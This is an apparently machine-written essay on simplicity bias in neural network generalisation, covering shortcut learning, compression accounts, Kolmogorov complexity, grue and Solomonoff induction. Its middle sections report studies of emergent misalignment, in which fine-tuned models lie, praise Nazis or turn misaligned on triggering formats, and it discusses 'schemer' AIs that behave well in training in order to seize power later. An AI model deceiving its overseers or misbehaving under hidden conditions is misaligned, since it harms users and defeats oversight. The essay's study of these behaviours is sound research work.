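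| Activation function | Digits | Clothing | House numbers | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| Learned on the same collection | 79.7 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.6 |
| Learned on CIFAR10 | 57.6 | 74.5 | 41.0 | 22.6 |

The activation function learned on CIFAR10 improves accuracy on that dataset but lowers it by 19 percentage points on digits, so it is no better than a ReLU as a general choice. With one hidden layer on the clothing pictures, ReLUs reached 53.1%, the average learned function 56.6% and the best one 57.2%. Since the average was close to the best, luck in the search doesn't explain the gains.

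Teney and colleagues checked whether complexity was responsible by adding up the rises and falls in each network's output along a straight line from one training example to another. By this measure, the more accurate regression networks computed more complex functions. They found no such relationship for classification.

They also tested 16 tabular datasets, on which ReLU networks usually did worse than boosted decision trees. In a table, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the correct label abruptly. Learned activation functions closed the gap with the trees. Among the networks, those with a separate learned function for each column did best, and they sometimes beat the trees. But the level of complexity that gave the best accuracy varied between datasets, and ReLUs already did quite well on some.

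The differences were largest in arithmetic with remainders, where networks with a learned activation function mastered addition modulo 27 about ten times faster than ReLU networks. Teney and colleagues also scored networks on 22 arithmetic and algebraic tasks by their speed or accuracy relative to the best result on each task. ReLU networks averaged 19.9%, while networks using a single activation function learned on all 22 tasks averaged 61.5%.

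The functions learned for modular addition look like sine waves, which suit a sum that returns to zero every 27 steps. One line of code can compute that sum, so the function is complex only in that its output rises and falls a lot. The experiment is therefore evidence against the bias of ReLU networks on this task, but not against a preference for short programs. Teney and colleagues also point out that simplicity is only one aspect of inductive bias. Some of their networks had the same measured complexity but different accuracy. All the networks were small and plain, and larger designs may already contain components that weaken the simplicity bias.

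### When a shortcut also fits the data

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues joined simple and complex images into one picture, so that either part was enough to predict the label, and found that networks could rely entirely on the simple part. Teney and colleagues ran a similar test with ten classes of digits and ten classes of CIFAR10 photographs. Their ReLU network learned only the digits. When they made the digits uninformative, its accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. An activation function learned for the photographs made the network use them more, but after enough further training the network again relied mainly on the digits.

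A rule like this is called a shortcut. It can have low risk on the task that supplied the training data and high risk on the task we care about. For example, a network can separate water birds from land birds by the background if most water birds in its training photographs are near water. It will then misclassify a duck on a lawn.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when a network will use the shortcut. As in the earlier calculation of how far a classifier can compress labels, they add the length of a rule's description to the length of the labels encoded with it. For a rule $p$ and $N$ training examples, the part of the total that depends on the rule is

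$$L(p)+N\,D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and $D(p)$ is the average number of bits per label that it wastes compared with the true probabilities. A learner that minimises this total will switch from a simple rule to a more complex and more accurate one when

$$N>\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}}-D_{\text{complex}}}.$$

Marty and colleagues tested this with coloured handwritten digits. The network had to say whether each digit was 5 or more. In one version, the shape of the digit always determined the label, and the colour, red or green, agreed with the label in 75% of the images. Encoding the labels takes about 0.81 bits each if the learner predicts from colour, and none if it predicts from shape. If the colour rule takes 20 bits to describe and the shape rule takes 1,000, the learner should switch from colour to shape at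 $980/0.81$, or about 1,200 examples. With 500 examples, the colour rule needs 426 bits in total for the rule and the labels, compared with 1,000 for the shape rule. With 5,000 examples, the colour rule needs about 4,080 bits, and the shape rule still needs 1,000. If the colour agreed with the label in 90% of the images, the switch would not come until about 2,100 examples.

More data helps here because the rule we want is the more accurate one, but in another version of the task more data eventually does harm. There, Marty and colleagues reversed 15% of the labels at random, so shape was right only 85% of the time. Red meant "5 or more" in half of the images and "less than 5" in the other half, so colour alone was useless. But a column of black and white pixels at the edge of each image showed which half it belonged to. Each half had its own set of up to a hundred pixel patterns. A network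 that memorised all the patterns could combine them with the colour and predict every label, including the reversed ones.

Suppose that rule takes 20,000 bits, while the shape rule again takes 1,000 bits plus 0.61 bits per label. Guessing takes one bit per label and needs no description. The shape rule needs fewer bits in total than guessing after about 2,600 examples, and the memorised patterns need fewer than the shape rule after about 31,000. Between those two sizes, we would expect the learner to use the shape of the digit. Beyond them, we would expect it to use the patterns and then fail on images with unfamiliar patterns at the edge.

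In both versions, more data gives the learner a rule with lower risk on the training task. Whether this helps depends on the test task. Marty and colleagues suggest limiting the training data in cases like the second one, to keep the network from learning the patterns. That would require knowing which features will remain reliable, and we can't learn this from the training data if every feature is reliable there.

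To apply the formula to real networks, the researchers needed a value for $L(p)$. They shuffled every feature except one, so that a network could learn only from that feature, and trained the network on larger and larger samples. They then added up the bits it wasted on new labels before its error settled. If a network wasted half a bit on each of the first 400 labels and a tenth of a bit on each of the next 2,000, $L(p)$ for its rule would be 400 bits.

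Across all the configurations, the predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with those observed in networks trained on all the features together. A network counted as having switched when shuffling the new feature reduced its accuracy more than shuffling the old one. Noisier colours made networks switch to shape earlier, and longer lists of patterns delayed the switch to memorising them. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the formula predicts a sudden change.

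The correlation is impressive, but the networks were small and the description lengths came from training similar networks. In these experiments, a feature has a "short description" if such a network learns it from few examples. The results show that we can predict which feature a network will use from how quickly it learns each one separately, but not that program length would predict the same thing.

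### The bias of a pretrained model

Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, a first round of training on varied data, shortens the description of rules that a network learns later. This matters for language models, which people usually train on a very large collection of text and then fine-tune on a much smaller dataset. If we count fine-tuning as the learning step, the pretrained model is part of the learner.

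Experiments on emergent misalignment show how much this can matter. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, although the fine-tuning data contained nothing of the kind (summarised in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

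Fine-tuning on similar but sound data rarely has this effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Another model, acting as judge, then classified 17% to 35% of their answers to a standard set of open-ended questions as misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) likewise reports that fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of four families of models.

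The size of the effect also depends on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters and found that those that started out better aligned tended to lose more alignment, with a correlation of −0.60. It also cites an experiment in which insecure code caused no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B.

### The same outputs in a different context

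Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a dataset in which the answers still contained insecure code but the users said they wanted it for educational purposes. They found no emergent misalignment in these models, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, changed the context more simply. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." to every training example without changing the requests or answers. When they removed the instruction for testing, emergent misalignment almost disappeared, although the models still wrote insecure code. A more specific instruction, which said that the model's code often had subtle errors, also worked, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors did not.

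Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so the model is under less pressure to change in general. A second paper on the method, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), offers related evidence. The more strongly an instruction brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, the less of it remains afterwards.

The compression formula can help us think about this, though nobody has measured the description lengths involved. Suppose a pretrained model needs 10 bits to describe the change "be malicious" and 25 bits to describe "write insecure code but be harmless otherwise". The model would predict the insecure code equally well after either change, so more examples of it will never make the total description of the change and the data shorter for the narrow change than for the broad one. The instruction to be evil removes much of the need for either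 change, because the original model would already predict bad answers after reading it.

Ordinary helpful conversations count against the broad change. If each one takes an extra half bit to encode under "be malicious", thirty of them cancel the 15-bit difference. But they don't count against a third possibility, "be malicious when a request resembles the insecure-code examples".

Dubiński and colleagues found behaviour of this sort when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they asked for the answers as Python strings, 25% were misaligned, and 22% were still misaligned when insecure code made up only 20% of the data. In a similar experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with poisonous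 ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

They also retested the educational dataset with GPT-4.1. Misalignment returned when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose. Instructions like the one used by Tan and colleagues could also bring it back, and in some cases an instruction with the opposite meaning could too. Changing the context of the training data had therefore changed when the models misbehaved, and the standard test had not detected this.

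### Is the broad solution easier to learn?

A 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues compared broad misalignment with misalignment confined to the fine-tuning task. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the study found that the broad solution was much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. If so, the model is biased towards a change that affects many situations, even when a narrower change would fit the examples.

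Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They looked for runs that fitted the advice as well as the others but caused less misalignment elsewhere. No run was clearly better. This is consistent with an easy broad solution, but they tested only one model and one dataset this way, and all the runs may have reached much the same solution.

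One explanation for the bias is that pretraining teaches a model about many kinds of character, and fine-tuning makes it act like a bad one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They found that the feature that best steered the model towards misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text.

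Vetter and colleagues found comparable features in open models. Artificially increasing one of them in a well-behaved model made 62% of its answers misaligned, a higher share than any of their harmful datasets had produced. They searched a million web documents for text that activated such features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

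Experiments by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues suggest that text written by people can also cause broad misalignment. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site. The answers with the most downvotes caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers caused some too. The question-and-answer format may therefore matter more than who wrote the text, although the two teams also used very different content.

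Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They took each model before fine-tuning and measured how far its representation of each test question was from its average representation of the fine-tuning questions. After fine-tuning, nearby questions received more evil answers than distant ones. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of models and datasets, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. These figures overstate how well distance predicts a single answer, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to twenty questions and reported the network layer that gave the best result.

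They also rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Changing the format cut emergent misalignment by about half on average. The internal change that made one model misaligned wasn't always the one that affected another. In one model, the changes due to medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, while the changes due to medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04.

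That result is hard to reconcile with a single evil character shared by all these models. It fits better with a collection of bad characters, each closer to some kinds of text than to others, and Vetter and colleagues did find several features with distinct effects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about all such explanations. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to undo misalignment almost at once, but the apparent effect was largely due to a difference in answer length.

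Despite these disagreements, there is good evidence that the outcome depends on the model before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used the original model's internal activity on each question to explain 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions. They also note that the original model can't determine everything, because the fine-tuning datasets didn't all produce the same pattern of scores. We therefore can't say how a fine-tuning dataset generalises without saying which model we fine-tune on it.

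### Counting the goals that fit

The learner's bias is also central to a dispute about the goals of future AI systems. In a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered "schemers", systems that behave well during training in order to gain power later. One argument for expecting schemers is that a system with almost any long-term goal might have a reason to behave well in training, because this could help it pursue the goal afterwards. Far fewer goals would make it behave well for the reasons its developers intended, so training seems likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith preferred a looser version, in which goals need not be equally likely but the large number of possible schemers is still a reason for concern.

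Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in a 2024 essay, *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, that similar reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalise. If we only counted the labellings of the mango grid that fit a sample, we would expect every learner to do badly, yet neural networks often generalise well from data that leave far more possibilities open. They conclude that the number of schemers that fit the training is no evidence that training will produce one.

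Defenders of the counting argument reply that this counts the wrong things. They would count programs and give shorter ones more weight. Suppose a program has $n$ bits that it needs in order to work and $m$ bits that could take any value. It has $2^m$ versions, each with a weight of $2^{-(n+m)}$, so their total weight is

$$2^m\times2^{-(n+m)}=2^{-n}.$$

Free bits don't change a program's total weight, because each one doubles the number of versions and halves the weight of each version. A program that memorises the training data needs more essential bits than one that uses a simple pattern, so it has less total weight. This explains why networks don't usually overfit. A schemer might still have a large weight if "pursue some long-term goal and behave well in training" takes few bits and the choice of goal is free.

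Even when the number of goals is fixed, their weights can change which kind is more likely. Suppose a million scheming goals and one intended goal fit the training, and the intended goal takes 8 bits to describe. If each scheming goal takes 30 bits, the intended goal is about four times as likely as all of them together. If each takes 20 bits, the scheming goals are together about 240 times as likely as the intended one.

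Belrose and Pope seem right that nothing can be predicted from the number alone, as the no-free-lunch theorems also show. But their comparison with overfitting doesn't show that schemers have little weight. A network that overfits makes errors on new examples, while a schemer would do well on them for as long as it had a reason to, so the good test results of neural networks are evidence against overfitting but tell us little about schemers. Defenders of the argument have not shown that a scheming goal has a short description for a real network. Emergent misalignment is at best indirect evidence that it does, since it shows that a broad change in behaviour can be easy to learn from training on bad examples, whereas schemers would have to arise from training that rewards good behaviour.

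### Why architecture and data augmentation matter

A commenter under *Deep learning as program synthesis* raised a more general objection. In practice, the choice of architecture makes a difference, and so does data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, such as the same photograph shifted by a few pixels. Neither should matter much if neural networks generalise because of a universal simplicity bias, so networks seem to need some other bias as well.

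The commenter's own suggested answer was that constant differences in description length matter when datasets are small. Suppose one learner needs 1,000 bits to describe a target, and another needs 6,000 because it lacks some useful building block. If both always return the simplest function that fits, Lattimore and Hutter's bound of roughly $2K(f)/m$ limits their errors to 10% and 60% respectively with 20,000 examples, and to 0.1% and 0.6% with two million. Both learners eventually do well, but the first needs only a sixth as much data for the same guarantee.

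Architecture and augmentation can supply the missing bits. Suppose a mango's colour determines whether it is good, and its softness makes no difference. We could choose an architecture that has no access to softness. Or we could augment the data by copying each tasted mango nine times, once for each other level of softness, and keeping its label. Either way, ten tastings, one for each step of colour, determine all hundred cells of the grid. Without either method, $2^{90}$ labellings would still fit the ten results, and the learner would have to rely on its bias to ignore softness.

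A learner with a general preference for simple functions might learn that softness is irrelevant, but it would need data to do so. A built-in assumption is therefore most useful when examples are scarce, and a universal simplicity bias does not fully explain how networks generalise from the amounts of data they actually have. The regression results of Teney and colleagues also suggest this, since a different activation function raised accuracy on house numbers by 11 percentage points with the same training data.

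This kind of assumption can also be wrong. If softness does matter, the learner without access to it can't learn to use it. The augmented data would mislead even a flexible learner, because many of the copies would have the wrong label. Augmentation therefore has to suit the task. A mirrored picture of a cat can keep its label, but a mirrored letter b looks like a d.

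## Does simplicity depend on the language of description?

A learner that lacks a useful building block may need 6,000 bits to describe a target that another learner can describe in 1,000. Neither number is the target's true complexity, because description length always depends on the language used. If changing the language can make any function simple, then the claim that real tasks have simple solutions means little until we specify a language.

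### Changing the computer

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program for a universal computer $U$. If we switch to another universal computer $V$, we can keep our old programs by putting an interpreter in front of them, which is a program that makes $V$ behave like $U$. If the interpreter takes $c$ bits, then

$$K_V(x)\le K_U(x)+c$$

for every string $x$. The same is true in the other direction, perhaps with a different constant. This is the invariance theorem. The constant doesn't depend on $x$, so it matters less and less as strings get longer.

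For everyday programming languages, the theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. Suppose the interpreters take 20,000 bits in each direction. Which of two strings is simpler can then depend on the computer only if the strings' complexities differ by 40,000 bits or less. On both computers, a million bits of 01 repeated will be simpler than a million coin tosses. But 40,000 bits is far more than the 38 bits that identify a rectangle on the mango grid, so we can't use the theorem to decide whether rectangles are simpler than circles.

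If we may choose the computer after seeing the string, nothing prevents us from choosing one that makes the string simple. Suppose we have the record of a million coin tosses, and let $V$ run every program as $U$ does, except that $V$ prints a million zeros whenever $U$ would print the record, and vice versa. $V$ is also universal, but on $V$ the coin tosses have a very short program, while the zeros need one of about a million bits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that the difference between two computers' complexities for a given sequence "can be literally anything" if we choose the computers afterwards.

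$U$ and $V$ can each be described as the other with a swap added, and the two descriptions have the same length. The swap is therefore no reason to dismiss $V$ as more arbitrary than $U$.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of this symmetry in the 1950s. In a version with a modern date, an object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and no one does. "Bleen" has the same definition with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" predicts that emeralds first examined in 2031 will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that they will be blue.

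In English the green hypothesis is simpler. Suppose a colour word takes 4 bits, and the date and the words "if" and "otherwise" together take 20. The green hypothesis then takes 4 bits, and the grue hypothesis takes 28, because it needs two colour words and the date. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior weight, the green hypothesis has $2^{24}$ (about 17 million) times the prior weight of the grue hypothesis.

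Now suppose that "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words and take 4 bits each. A speaker of this language who wants to say that emeralds are green has to say that they are grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, which takes 28 bits. The odds are now 17 million to 1 in favour of grue. Emeralds examined before 2030 fit both hypotheses equally well, so examining more of them before then doesn't change the odds in either language.

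Goodman argued that the date in grue's definition is no reason to suspect it, because which definitions mention a date depends on the starting vocabulary. If we start from "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" mentions one. The constant in the invariance theorem is tiny here, since an English speaker could read anything in the other language with a two-entry dictionary of about 56 bits. Even that difference is enough to reverse the prediction.

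*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* applies this puzzle to AI safety. Let $E$ be a condition that holds throughout a system's training but not after its release, and call a response "saferous" if it is safe while $E$ holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response that developers train the system on is then also saferous. The models that Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned show that this problem arises in practice. They answered ordinary questions well but became misaligned when a question's format resembled the insecure code.

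### Every preference is a preference for simplicity

The same freedom exists for priors. If a learner gives the function $x$ a prior probability $\nu(x)$, there is a code in which $x$ has a codeword of

$$\Big\lceil \log_2\frac{1}{\nu(x)}\Big\rceil$$

bits and no codeword is the beginning of another. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, for example, the codewords could be 0, 10, 110 and 111. The learner's favourite function always has the shortest codeword, even if it is a patternless labelling of the mango grid. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland conclude that "simplicity" seems to be a catch-all term for any preference we might have.

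The choice of language affects the earlier counterexample, in which a rectangle is altered by a million coin tosses and the learner has the record of the tosses built in. We could describe this as a complex bias matching a complex target. But in a language that also has the record built in, the target is just a rectangle, and the learner favours simple functions. Unless the language is fixed, both descriptions are available, and "the learner and the task are both simple" means only that the learner's bias suits the task, which the no-free-lunch theorems already require.

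### A missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent explanations of deep learning rely on this vagueness. Classical theorems link the capacity of a class to the generalisation gap. We can reasonably call a class with low capacity simple, because it has few ways of fitting arbitrary labels. But its members may still be complex, like the thousand guessing functions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl noted in 1978 that the simplicity of the members is "only incidental" to arguments of this kind.

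Recent accounts appeal instead to a property of the single function that a network returns. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the same three steps in many of these accounts. Researchers first identify a bias towards some of the functions that fit the data perfectly, such as gradient descent's tendency towards a small norm. They then interpret the small norm as a form of simplicity, and finally assume that simpler functions generalise better.

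As a model grows, its test error often falls and then rises to a peak when the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. In double descent, the error falls again as the model grows further. Mikhail Belkin's explanation is that a larger class of functions includes smoother functions that fit the data, and the learner selects the smoothest. He calls this choice "a very pure form of Occam's razor". The smoothest fitting function in a larger class is at least as smooth as the smoothest in a smaller class it contains, but this explains the second fall only if smoother functions tend to be closer to the target.

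Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single function to good generalisation, and they doubt that a robust one exists, because such simplicity depends on a language. They say that people use the word "simplicity" in place of the missing theorem, which makes a substantial assumption about the task look like an application of a familiar principle. The choice of language is part of that assumption. For example, a function's norm depends on how we parametrise the functions, so we need a reason to trust the parametrisation as well as an explanation of why functions with a small norm should be close to the target.

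Their contrast between old and new explanations is sharper for the generalisation gap than for the risk. They acknowledge that the classical theory can't guarantee low risk without an assumption about the task either, but if that assumption is wrong, the training error will usually be high, as in the modulo-19 example. A network that can fit anything has zero training error whether or not its bias suits the task, so we can't use the training error to detect a wrong assumption.

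### Bounds for functions with short descriptions

The best reply is that there is a theorem about single functions after all, the bound with a prior that Andrew Gordon Wilson recommends in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Suppose we fix a language before seeing the data, in which no description is the beginning of another, and give each function $h$ a weight of $2^{-\ell(h)}$, where $\ell(h)$ is the length of its description in bits. The bound is then

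$$|L_{\mathcal D}(h)-L_S(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ell(h)\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

which holds for every function at once with probability at least $1-\delta$.

With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the gap is at most 0.08 for a function that takes 1,000 bits to describe and at most 0.26 for one that takes 10,000. For a function of 166,000 bits, which is enough to store all the training labels of CIFAR10, the bound is above 1, so it is useless. Researchers have calculated related bounds for compressed versions of large networks, and these are informative even for networks trained on ImageNet.

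Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that these bounds depend on the prior, and are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to have short descriptions under it. This is an assumption about the task, which Lotfi and colleagues, who calculated some of the tightest bounds in 2022, justify by pointing to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets. The theorem holds for any language fixed in advance. If we had given some patternless function a one-bit description in advance, its gap would be at most 0.007, but its training error would almost certainly be terrible, so the bound would be useless. Bounds based on the size of a network's weights don't solve this problem either. They use the norm to pick out a class and then apply a theorem about classes, and they are typically vacuous for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

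The answer seems right, but the bounds are still useful. If a function with a short description fits a large sample, the bound guarantees that it has low risk, assuming only that the examples are independent draws. The good fit of a short description shows that the data have structure, so we don't have to assume it. The bound doesn't explain why such a function exists or why training found it. Furman's claim includes both, and the bound lets us use them to predict error, but it gives no reason to believe either.

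### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction seems to avoid the need to choose a bias by including every computable pattern. It predicts a sequence one bit at a time. A predictor assigns a probability to each possible next bit, and its loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability it assigned to the actual next bit. Assigning 0.5 to both possibilities always gives a loss of 1 bit.

We can combine a list of predictors $\nu_1,\nu_2,\dots$ into one by giving them weights $w_i$ that add up to at most 1:

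$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x).$$

Here $\nu_i(x)$ is the probability that predictor $i$ gives to the whole sequence $x$. Since the mixture's probability $\xi(x)$ is at least $w_i\nu_i(x)$, its total loss exceeds predictor $i$'s by at most $\log_2(1/w_i)$ bits. For a predictor with a weight of 1/1,024, the difference is at most 10 bits on every sequence, regardless of length.

Solomonoff included every program in the mixture and halved a program's weight for each extra bit of its length. This is equivalent to giving a universal computer a series of coin flips as its program. $M(x)$ is the probability that the computer's output begins with $x$, and the predicted probability that 1 comes next is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

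No computer can calculate these predictions, and an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that better engineering wouldn't help. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by working out the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gave 0.5 or less. Some other computable predictor then gets every bit right with no loss, while the original loses at least 1 bit at each step. So no computable predictor can keep its total loss within a fixed number of bits of every other's. The argument doesn't apply to the Solomonoff mixture, but only because the mixture isn't computable. We can approximate its predictions more and more closely, but we can't tell how close we are at any stage.

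Supporters treat the mixture as an ideal for practical systems to approximate. Sterkenburg objects that describing such systems this way is uninformative, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some universal computer. For example, one poor rule gives a probability of 0.9 to the opposite of the last bit. We can design a universal computer that follows this rule unless its program begins with a thousand 1s, in which case it runs the rest of the program normally. If we only have the resources to examine programs of up to a thousand bits, our approximation is the poor rule.

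Sterkenburg also doubts that Solomonoff induction supports Occam's razor. The method eventually predicts every computable pattern well because it gives each one some positive weight, and the particular weights don't matter for that. No approximation that a computer can run keeps this property. Mingard and colleagues had suggested a similarity between Solomonoff induction and neural networks, which they found to favour functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting, but thinks it identifies one particular bias, and that calling this bias a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity adds nothing. The next step, in Sterkenburg's view, is to ask which data the bias suits.

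### Simplicity relative to available information

Ebtekar and colleagues defend Solomonoff induction by giving up on absolute simplicity and asking instead how accessible something is to a learner with certain information. To give you the text of *Hamlet*, somebody could send all of it, a compressed file if you have the program to unpack it, a short download command if you have an internet connection, or just the words "Text of Hamlet" if you know where to find a copy. The shortest message that works depends on what you already have, which they call your information vantage point.

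They represent this information as a string $q$ that a universal computer $U$ can look up while it runs. For an AI system, $q$ might contain its disks and a snapshot of the web. $M^q(x)$ is the probability that the computer's output begins with $x$ when it has access to $q$ and runs a program generated by coin flips. Any programming language we already use is somewhere in $q$, so a program written in it needs only a short pointer to the interpreter. The learner's circumstances determine $q$, so nobody can choose it afterwards to make a favourite hypothesis simple.

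Their main theorem compares $M^q$ with any rival predictor. Let $p$ be the rival's code and $\mu_p$ its predictions, and let $L(\nu,x)=\log_2\frac{1}{\nu(x)}$ be the total loss of a predictor $\nu$ on the data $x$. The information that $p$ contains about $x$, beyond what is already in $q$, is

$$MI^q(p:x)=\log_2\frac{M^{p\oplus q}(x)}{M^q(x)},$$

where $p\oplus q$ means that the computer can look up both strings. This is the number of bits that access to $p$ would save in predicting $x$. The theorem is that

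$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\le MI^q(p:x)+c,$$

where the constant $c$ depends only on $U$. In words, a rival can do substantially better than $M^q$ only if its code contains information about the data that the learner didn't have.

The proof is short. By the definition of loss, the left-hand side equals

$$\log_2\frac{\mu_p(x)}{M^q(x)}.$$

Now consider a computer that can look up $p$ and receives coin flips as its program. With some fixed probability, those flips begin with a short instruction to run $p$ and to use the remaining flips for any random choices that $p$ makes. $M^p(x)$ is therefore at least a fixed fraction of $\mu_p(x)$, and replacing $\mu_p(x)$ with $M^p(x)$ adds at most a constant to the limit. We can then split the new expression in two:

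$$\log_2\frac{M^p(x)}{M^q(x)}=\log_2\frac{M^{p\oplus q}(x)}{M^q(x)}-\log_2\frac{M^{p\oplus q}(x)}{M^p(x)}.$$

The first term on the right is $MI^q(p:x)$. The second is the information that $q$ adds when $p$ is already known. It can't be much below zero, because a short program can ignore $q$. Dropping it therefore loosens the bound by at most another constant, which completes the proof.

Suppose the data are a thousand coin tosses and the rival's code contains a record of them. The rival loses nothing, while $M^q$ loses about 1,000 bits, the amount of information about the tosses in the rival's code. If the code instead contains an endless string of random bits unrelated to the data, those bits give the rival no advantage. An older version of the bound used the complexity of the rival's whole code and would be useless in this second case, because that complexity is infinite.

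Suppose a program of $r$ bits uses $q$ and random bits to write the code for a rival predictor. A second theorem shows that, on average, this code contains at most $r$ bits of new information about the data, plus a constant. So we can't get a predictor that does much better than $M^q$ by writing a short program, except by luck.

### What the regret theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't guarantee that $M^q$ will predict well. On fair coin tosses that nobody has recorded, $M^q$ loses about 1 bit per toss, as does the best competing predictor. The theorem also doesn't settle whether emeralds are green or grue. Suppose that, given what we know, it takes 10 bits to specify a predictor that predicts green emeralds and 30 bits to specify one that predicts grue ones. $M^q$ then loses at most about 10 bits more than the green predictor if emeralds stay green, and at most about 30 bits more than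 the grue predictor if they turn blue. Both statements are true whatever happens in 2030, so they don't tell us which predictor is right.

Ebtekar and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on the world. If a computable random process generates the data, and describing the process takes $k$ bits given $q$, then the expected total loss of $M^q$ is at most about $k$ bits above that of the best possible predictor. For a 500-bit process and 100,000 predictions, the excess is at most about 0.005 bits per prediction on average. They consider this result weaker because we can't know that $k$ is small, whereas we know something about which rival predictors anyone could build. This is the bound that resembles Furman's claim. It guarantees nearly the best possible predictions if the world is simple relative to what the learner already has, but it doesn't show that the world is simple in this sense.

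The regret theorem is also limited to logarithmic loss. If we count mistakes instead, there is a sequence on which $M^q$ predicts every bit wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. That sequence is not computable, so it may never come up in practice. Ebtekar and colleagues leave a more general bound to future work.

$M^q$ isn't computable either, so its guarantee doesn't apply to any system people can build. Ebtekar and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence that current AI systems roughly approximate it, but Sterkenburg's objection still applies to that suggestion. Testing the suggestion would require specifying $U$, $q$ and the limits on computing time, then measuring how much worse a real system does than the resulting predictor.

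The theorem shows why a learner who favours accessible predictors need not regret doing so, which is a good reason to adopt such a bias. It doesn't answer the question Sterkenburg and colleagues asked, which was why simple functions should be close to the target, or explain why neural networks have low error on photographs.

### Weak constraints

Some researchers think simplicity is the wrong property to look at. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, argues that simplicity is a property of a hypothesis's form (how we write it down), while generalisation is a property of its function (what it does). On his account, the hypotheses that generalise are those that impose weak constraints, meaning constraints that rule out little.

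For example, suppose our buyer has tasted several good mangoes, all with a softness between 0.4 and 0.6. "Good mangoes have a softness between 0.4 and 0.6" and "good mangoes have a softness between 0.3 and 0.7" are equally long and both fit. The second rules out less, so it is more likely to be true of the next good mango. There must be a limit to this, since the weakest constraint, a softness between 0 and 1, doesn't help the buyer choose a mango.

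Bennett reports that, in earlier experiments, choosing weak constraints over simple forms improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500%. He also proves that all constraints can take equally simple forms, regardless of how weak they are. He suggests that simplicity and generalisation are still correlated in practice because they have a common cause, not because simplicity causes generalisation. If a process such as natural selection favours versatility, and only a limited number of forms are available, then efficiency requires weak constraints to take the simple forms.

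The distinction between form and function is sound, and it is essentially the point of the grue example. The experimental improvement is large, but the experiment compared two rules for choosing hypotheses, so it is not evidence about what trained neural networks do. Weakness, like simplicity, may depend on the choice of language. A constraint is clearly weaker than another if it allows everything the other allows and more. But if each allows some things the other rules out, we have to count or weigh the possibilities, and the result can depend on how we divide them up.

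### Local facts instead of a general rule

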